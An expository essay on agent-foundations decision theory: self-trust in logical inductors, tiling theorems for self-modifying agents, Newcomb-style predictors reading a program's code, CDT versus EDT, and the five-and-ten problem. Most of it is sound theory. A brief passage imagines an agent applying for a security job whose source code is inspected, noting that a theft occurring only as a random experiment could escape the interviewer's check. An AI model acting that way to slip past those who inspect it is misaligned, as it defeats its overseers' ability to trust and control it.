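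In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proved that one kind of reasoner can trust its own later beliefs. Their logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day as it finds more proofs. It treats these probabilities as prices in a betting market and has to set them so that no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

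For example, suppose a logical inductor has not yet determined whether a certain enormous number is prime. Next week, its probability that the number is prime will be either 90% or 10%, and today it gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. Its probability today that the number is prime should then be 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 30%. If it were given next week's probability today, and that was 90%, it should move to about 90% at once. The self-trust theorem establishes roughly this second property. Conditional on its probability for a statement exceeding p on a given later day, the inductor gives the statement a probability of at least about p today.

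This holds in the limit, as the inductor runs longer and longer, for any series of statements that a program can generate efficiently. It does not guarantee that the inductor's beliefs are sensible on any particular day. It also covers only the inductor's own later beliefs, not the actions of a successor, which may affect the world in ways that beliefs about prime numbers do not.

### Tiling without proofs

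*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) looks for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would not interfere with its later decisions. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that probabilistic agents trust their successors.

Here, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. A set of properties tiles if, at each stage, an agent with these properties trusts its later stages not to lose them, so the properties repeat like the pattern on a tiled floor. The trusted agent can also be a separate agent. A person deciding whether to rely on an AI system faces a similar question, and so does an AI system deciding whether to let people change it.

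Their theorems concern Dai's updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses actions by their expected value under its prior beliefs. In the revised version, the agent chooses its response to every possible observation in one calculation. Suppose a robot uses a soldering iron to rewire itself so that it will lock the door in the evening. It could instead have chosen from the beginning to pretend to use the soldering iron and lock the door that evening anyway. Demski and colleagues assume that policies with the same outward behaviour, like these two, have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification.

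They call this assumption fairness. Some such assumption is necessary, because an environment could punish agents that don't modify themselves. But fairness also excludes much of what Orseau and Ring wanted to include. It allows a customer who trades with anyone who will deliver the goods, but rules out one who trades only with agents that have rewired themselves. It also rules out a thermometer that responds to the heat of a computation. A rewrite that produces the same actions with less heat could be valuable under the criterion, but it has no value if fairness is assumed.

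The theorem also involves little trust, since the agent makes all its decisions at once. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a powerful agent will have to do new thinking in new situations, and a good theorem should let it trust the conclusions it reaches without knowing them in advance.

They therefore turn to Dai's original version, which chooses one response at a time. An agent that uses this version can have trouble coordinating with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks that its other choice is red with probability 0.8, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green $2, so it presses red. It would prefer to rewire itself to press green both times.

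A second theorem avoids this by assuming that whenever another policy is at least as good overall, each of its actions also looks at least as good when considered separately. Given this assumption and fairness, the original version never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues concede that the result depends mostly on this assumption, which amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

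### What the agent must expect of its later choice

The third theorem comes closer to the intended result. Suppose the robot can use its soldering iron in the morning to determine what it will do in the evening. Under the theorem's assumptions, the robot has no strict preference for doing so, even though it does not know what it would otherwise choose.

The theorem allows each self-modification to change only one response, and the new response cannot be another self-modification. It also requires a more detailed form of fairness, in which soldering in "lock the door" is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder and locking the door anyway. Self-modification can therefore never be worth more than the best combination of an ordinary morning action and an evening action.

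The robot must then believe it will reach this value without the soldering iron. It knows it will choose its evening action by Dai's rule, but not which action the rule will select. Under one assumption, the evening action the rule selects on its own is also the evening part of the best combination. Another assumption, which Demski and colleagues call faith in joint argmax, is that the robot expects at least as much value from "whatever evening action turns out to be best" as from the best specific action it could name.

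Suppose the best combination includes locking the door and is worth 0.85. If the robot expects at least 0.85 from leaving the evening choice to its later self, it has no reason to fix that choice now. If it expects only 0.80 because its later self might miscalculate, it may prefer to commit now to locking the door.

The theorem holds even if the robot doesn't know what its later action will be, but only if it doesn't underestimate how good that action will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. They think the assumption almost violates the idea behind Vingean reflection. Because the theorem assumes that the agent has this confidence in itself, it does not explain why the agent should have it. Wyeth's islander lacked this confidence and stayed on shore because he expected to drown.

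The calculation also requires the agent to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, since it reasons about the expectations it will use later. Demski and colleagues suggest working within the system that Christiano and colleagues designed for this. That system is not computationally feasible, though, and Fallenstein's result suggests that such a theorem would also need checking for procrastination.

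The limit to one changed response is severe. They expect that future theorems can relax it, but doubt that it can disappear completely for agents that learn from experience. An agent that permanently changes itself will not have seen all the consequences at any finite time, so it cannot learn from experience whether the change was good.

### Agents that have not finished thinking

A more realistic agent would be uncertain about the results of its own calculations. Demski and colleagues propose logical induction as a starting point, but it is hard to combine with updateless decision theory. An updateless agent acts on the commitments that looked best under its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost arbitrary because it has done very little computation by then.

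Demski and colleagues use a variation on counterfactual mugging, a coin-toss problem that Vladimir Nesov published in 2009, to show when an agent should use later information. The agent sees some practice tosses of a coin of unknown bias, and then a predictor tosses the coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid after heads. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over all the practice tosses that might have occurred, the agent should ignore them and treat the coin as fair. Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat the results of its thinking in the same way, using them unless ignoring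 them has an advantage.

Another problem is that a policy for such an agent has to specify an action for every state of belief it might reach. At any time, a logical inductor has probabilities for only finitely many statements. A statement that lists all these probabilities is longer than any of those statements, so the inductor has no probability for it. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that can also assign probabilities to these long statements. Demski and colleagues conjecture that using this inductor, along with a few other conditions, would lead to a better tiling theorem, but they have not proved it.

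Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, relaxed a different assumption. *Understanding Trust* treats self-modifications as a special class of actions whose effects are certain. In *understanding trust project update*, Demski explains that the agent in the newer paper assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This suits an embedded agent better, since a robot can damage its processor by walking into the wrong room as well as by modifying it with a soldering iron. He considers the paper an incremental improvement.

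*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to replace the agent's confidence in itself with learning. It first shows that an error in this confidence does not grow through the proof. If the robot expects 0.80 from its later choice instead of 0.85, soldering can look at most 0.05 better than leaving the choice alone. The paper then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same decision and learns from the rewards, and claims that, under further conditions, the average error over time goes to zero. One version of the result assumes that the agent's responses to different observations are independent in a certain sense, and another requires the agent to keep exploring.

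Even if these proofs are correct, a vanishing average error is a weak guarantee for an agent that can damage itself. An agent that makes a mistake at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes only seven mistakes in its first million steps, and its average error goes to zero. But one of those mistakes could be a rewrite that permanently disables the agent. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* has a more modest goal, which is approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. This avoids the need for a complete proof, but it leaves open what the successor will do afterward.

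Demski acknowledges in *coherent care* that updateless decision theory requires a prior as well as a description of the current situation. He thinks this requirement could be a serious drawback when one agent has concepts that another lacks, as may happen between people and AI systems. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the next problem he proposes is when one logical inductor should trust another. The first represents the progress of human science and philosophy, and the second represents the progress of AI.

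## What "if this program were installed" means

An agent deciding whether to trust a successor has to work out what would happen if it installed that successor. The designer in Orseau and Ring's criterion has to do the same for every initial program of at most l bits. She will install only one of them, so the values she assigns to the others are based on events that never happen. Philosophers have long disagreed about how to evaluate actions an agent does not take, and the same disagreement applies to programs that nobody installs.

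### Actions, policies and physical agents

In *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, Wyeth sorts theories of rational choice by what they select. An action theory treats the decision-maker as separate from the rest of the universe and selects the best action. A policy theory selects the best policy and covers cases where details of the policy may leak out and affect the world directly, as when one spouse can tell that the other is unfaithful. An agent theory selects the best physical agent to build, so it also has to account for the computation the agent needs.

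| Theory | What it selects | What the world can respond to | Criteria of this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action theory | An action | The action | AIXI |
| Policy theory | A policy | The action and the policy | Orseau and Ring's space-embedded agent, Dai's updateless decision theory |
| Agent theory | A physical agent | Anything about the agent, including its heat and speed | Bounded optimality, space-time embedded intelligence |

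Wyeth lists Orseau and Ring's paper under policy theory and adds that they also attempted an agent theory. Their space-embedded agent belongs to policy theory because the environment can read its code but its computation is not limited. Their final criterion belongs to agent theory. Bounded optimality is only partly an agent theory, since it still separates the machine from the rest of the environment. Joint AIXI falls between the first two types because it selects an action but treats that action as evidence about the world.

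Wyeth notes that the best thing to build may not even be intelligent, and may instead be a boat if the world is about to flood.

### A predictor that reads the program

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows why these distinctions matter. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected one-boxing.

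*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) restates Nozick's two arguments. The first is that if the agent takes both boxes, the predictor has most likely foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so the agent should take only the opaque box. The second is that the prediction has already been made, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, so the agent should take both. Evidential decision theory (EDT) follows the first argument and judges an action by what it indicates about the world. Causal decision theory (CDT) follows the second and judges an action only by its effects. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3% favoured one-boxing.

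The problem is easier for Orseau and Ring's designer. Suppose she installs a program, the predictor reads it, and only then does the predictor fill the boxes. If its forecast is right 99% of the time, the two kinds of program have these expected payoffs:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Dividing by $1,001,000 would turn the payoffs into utilities between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking. Under both CDT and EDT, she should install the one-boxing program, because her choice comes before the forecast and helps cause it.

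One-boxing has the higher expected payoff as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues argue that such problems are fairly common, since a predictor barely better than chance is enough when the stakes are high. An AI system is especially easy to predict if others have its source code. Wyeth agrees that a designer should build a one-boxer for a universe with many such predictors. But he thinks it is unclear, without experience of these predictors, which patterns of code or neurons they would reward.

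### Reapplying the criterion after the forecast

Suppose the one-boxing program can rewrite itself after the predictor has filled the boxes, and it uses the criterion to choose its next version. The history already includes π₁, the only program the predictor read, so the opaque box contains the million with probability 0.99 whichever successor the program installs. A one-boxing successor is worth $990,000 and a two-boxing successor $991,000, so the criterion ranks the two-boxing successor first.

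But a program that reapplies the criterion at this point is a different initial program. The predictor reads it, predicts that it will take both boxes, and usually leaves the opaque box empty, so its expected payoff is only $11,000. The best initial program takes one box and does not reconsider. So the program that ranks first by the criterion need not maximise it at later steps.

Orseau and Ring do not discuss this case, so the conclusion is an inference from their formula, which maximizes only once, over π₁. The conflict arises because the environment responds to the program's text. If it responded only to the program's outputs, and computation and memory were unlimited, a program that made the best choice at every step would also be the best initial program.

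Work on commitment supports the same conclusion. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note that what a CDT agent would have wanted to commit to before facing a decision depends on when it commits and how the predictor works. If the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth, a commitment made after birth can't affect the forecast, so CDT still recommends two-boxing. In the rewriting example, π₁ plays the role of the DNA.

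Soares and Fallenstein give a closer parallel in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). A rogue researcher has obtained an agent's original source code and is deciding whether to blackmail the agent with a virus. The agent can still modify itself before the researcher decides. It would do better to become an agent that refuses to pay, because the researcher could deduce the refusal from the original code and would not release the virus. But a CDT agent treats its own behaviour and the researcher's deductions as causally unconnected, so it judges paying to be the best action, as does any successor it would choose. They add that EDT is unstable under self-modification for similar reasons.

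*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) represents the agent's decision and its decision rule as separate variables, with the predictor's forecast depending on the rule. Two-boxing is better if only the decision changes, because the forecast stays the same, while one-boxing is better if the rule changes, because the decision and the forecast both change with it. Orseau and Ring's designer sets the rule before the predictor reads it, but a program that reapplies the criterion after the forecast can change only the decision.

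Committing to one-box can also be expensive for an agent that wasn't programmed to do it. In a variant of Newcomb's problem by Everitt and colleagues, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that costs it another $2,000 if it two-boxes. A CDT agent signs if the predictor has not yet made its forecast. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, signing gets the agent $690,000 on average instead of $11,000. A designer who installs a one-boxing program gets the same commitment without paying the $300,000.

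The inference may fail if the predictor works by running the program. The program then cannot tell whether it is facing real boxes or is part of the predictor's simulation. Cooper and colleagues consider an agent that thinks the two equally likely. In the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to add $1,000,000, while in reality one-boxing loses the agent $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by $499,500 on average, even for a CDT agent. By the same calculation, one-boxing is better whenever the probability of being in the simulation is above about 0.1%. Wyeth gives this argument as his own reason for one-boxing.

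This does not obviously help against a predictor that analyses the code without running it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify even with a prediction of itself, and extend the approach to many such cases. But they find problems in which no reasonable beliefs of this kind always let a CDT agent follow the policy it would have committed to.

### Whether the conflict is a defect

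Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) that a theory that tells agents to replace it as soon as possible is a weak candidate for the correct account of rational choice. Some causal decision theorists, including Burgess and Joyce, accept that a rational agent may be inconsistent over time. The objection matters little for a designer who applies Orseau and Ring's criterion once, but it matters more for Fallenstein and Soares's self-improving agent. After the boxes are full, that agent would install a successor that takes both boxes today but takes only one tomorrow if another predictor is going to read its new code.

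*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes a general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. The post separates this commitment from the choice between CDT and EDT, and tests it on a case adapted from the philosopher Will MacAskill. A person sees a bomb in the left box. The right box contains only a glitter bomb, which would take hours to clean up. A predictor that errs once in 10²⁴ cases would have put the bomb in the left box only if it expected the person to choose right. Someone committed to choosing left would almost always find the left box empty, but if the predictor errs, they keep their commitment and burn to death.

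Orseau and Ring's criterion ranks "choose left" first among initial programs if the designer would accept a one in 10²⁴ risk of death to avoid the cleaning. A program that reapplied the criterion after seeing the bomb would choose right. Choosing left is hard to accept as advice to the person in the room, but easier to defend as a design choice made in advance, when the bomb will almost certainly never appear.

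Demski and Garrabrant describe a less extreme case. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob cannot see her reactions, but he is good at working out how she reasons. If Alice always hides her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents. If she shows only low cards, a hidden card must be high, so she loses nothing half the time and $1 the other half, an average of 50 cents. It is therefore better to install a program that always hides the card, although showing a low card always looks better once Alice has drawn it.

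### When the predictor has studied the designer

In Newcomb's problem as described so far, the designer can vary π₁ while leaving the rest of the world unchanged. But Orseau and Ring accept that programmers are part of the environment, so a predictor could study them instead of the program. Suppose it reads the designer's notes and fills the boxes before she has chosen a program, and its forecast is again right 99% of the time. According to EDT, a one-boxing program is still worth $990,000 and a two-boxing program $11,000, because her choice is evidence of what the predictor forecast. According to CDT, her choice cannot affect the boxes, so if she thinks the million is there with probability 0.5, the one-boxing program is worth $500,000 and the two-boxing program $501,000.

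Everitt and colleagues extend both theories to agents that act repeatedly. Their environment has a hidden state s, which the agent cannot observe but which may influence both its actions and its percepts. If μ is the agent's model of the environment, the expected utility of the next percept after history h and action a is

EDT: Σ μ(s | h, a) · E[u | s, h, a]

CDT: Σ μ(s | h) · E[u | s, h, a]

summed over all hidden states s. The only difference is whether the action changes the probabilities of the hidden states. In the example, s is whether the opaque box contains the million.

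EDT does not always do better than CDT. In one hypothetical case, a parasite makes people fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and does not cause infection, but infected people are more likely to do it. EDT advises against petting the kitten because petting it would be evidence of infection. CDT recommends petting it, and the agent enjoys the kitten without becoming any sicker. Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

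For repeated decisions, EDT has two versions, in which the agent treats either only its next action or its whole future policy as evidence. Suppose the agent might meet a kitten later, and can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If the agent uses its whole policy as evidence, it notes that it would leave a kitten alone, takes this as evidence that it doesn't have the parasite, and skips the doctor. If it uses only its next action, it lacks that evidence and sees the doctor. CDT has only one version, because planned interventions give no evidence about the hidden state. An evidential designer resembles the agent that uses its whole policy, since installing a program determines how the agent will respond in every situation.

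The evidential version also has trouble with later decisions. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing it. As MacDermott and colleagues explain, both CDT and EDT recommend two-boxing here, because the agent can already see what the boxes contain. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, a program that always takes both boxes averages $11,000. A program that leaves the $1,000 behind when it sees the million, but takes it when the other box is empty, averages $990,010.

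Orseau and Ring's formula can be used with either theory. For each π₁, ρ gives the probabilities of what follows. Leonard Savage's older decision theory also uses one probability distribution for each action, and Everitt and colleagues show that either CDT or EDT can supply these distributions. In the example with the notes, the designer therefore makes the choice about one-boxing when she writes ρ.

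A randomised trial would give the causal reading a practical meaning. MacDermott and colleagues suggest randomly assigning actions to similar agents, using a method no predictor could foresee. A laboratory could also toss a coin to decide which program to install. If the predictor reads the installed program, one-boxers will do far better in the trial. If it has read only the designer's notes, the coin toss makes the choice of program independent of those notes, and two-boxers will get $1,000 more.

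However, a random trial may not show what happens when people choose a program in the usual way. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. An applicant that planned to steal would not get the job, but a theft that occurs only as a random experiment might benefit the applicant, because the interviewer cannot foresee it or may not think a single anomaly is worth punishing.

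### The five-and-ten problem

A further difficulty arises if ρ is deterministic and also covers the designer. Her world then leads to one initial program, say A, and she could not install B in a world with the same laws and the same past. To find the value of B, EDT would have to condition on an event of probability zero, which means dividing zero by zero. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every action a positive probability, even though the agent's policy is deterministic. CDT can still assign B a value, because it replaces whatever determined the choice with the choice of B. But the resulting world violates its own laws at that point, and somebody has to specify where the violation occurs.

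Orseau and Ring avoid the difficulty by starting the history at π₁ and assigning no probability to π₁ itself. Demski and Garrabrant object that anyone who can swap one agent for another has already divided the universe into an agent and a world with a place for it, and that making this division is most of the task. The agent has to make it from inside the world.

Their five-and-ten problem shows how this can go wrong. A program can take $5 or $10 and is designed to get as much money as possible. It can reason from its own code and the rule that it receives whatever it takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds one with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0".

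1. If the program finds a proof of P, it takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true in formal logic, where "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the program's theory can prove this from the code.
4. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof. A long enough search finds it, and the program takes the $5.

The second half of P is false as a claim about what would happen, because taking the $10 would yield $10. But the program never takes the $10, so it never observes the mistake, and further reasoning does not help.

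A program that looks for the shortest proofs first does take the $10 in this simple case, but if the payoffs come from a process that is harder to analyse, the misleading proof may be shorter. Making the agent somewhat uncertain about which action it will take does not reliably help either. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always goes left and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous only because it associates going right with the damage. A designer could make a similar mistake by assuming that she would install B only if she were too tired to check it for errors.

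### Two kinds of uncertainty

The designer may be uncertain about which world she lives in. Even if she knows the world and a program exactly, she may not know what the program will do, because she has not worked it out. This second kind of uncertainty is called logical uncertainty. Another example is not knowing whether some enormous number is prime.

Orseau and Ring's ρ represents the first kind and ordinary chance, but not the second kind, because a probability distribution that gives some facts probability 1 must also give probability 1 to all their logical consequences. Suppose the designer knows everything about the dangerous workshop and the code of "search, build, then work", but cannot tell whether the search will take two steps or twenty. The program is worth 0.257 in the first case and about 0.0007 in the second. If she thinks the two equally likely, her estimate is 0.129, but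 the criterion assigns the program whichever of the two exact values is correct.

Logical uncertainty can also affect the choice of a successor after the predictor has filled the boxes. An agent that knows π₁ and everything that follows from it learns nothing new from its choice about what the predictor found in π₁. But an agent that has not yet worked out what its own code will do could treat its choice as evidence about the prediction. If it reasons by EDT, it might then keep the one-boxing successor.

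Such an agent is difficult to describe with ordinary probabilities. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable probability distribution can be consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. An agent could start with inconsistent probabilities and correct them whenever it proves something, but its beliefs may then swing without settling. Someone who has worked out other consequences of the same theory could also offer it bets that it is sure to lose. Logical inductors have to resist such bets only from traders with efficient strategies.

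Kosoy's first metric allows any supposition that no proof below a length limit refutes. This lets the designer compare programs even when ρ determines which one she will install. However, the comparison depends on the limit, and if the limit is high enough, proofs can refute the supposition that she installs any program other than the one she actually installs.
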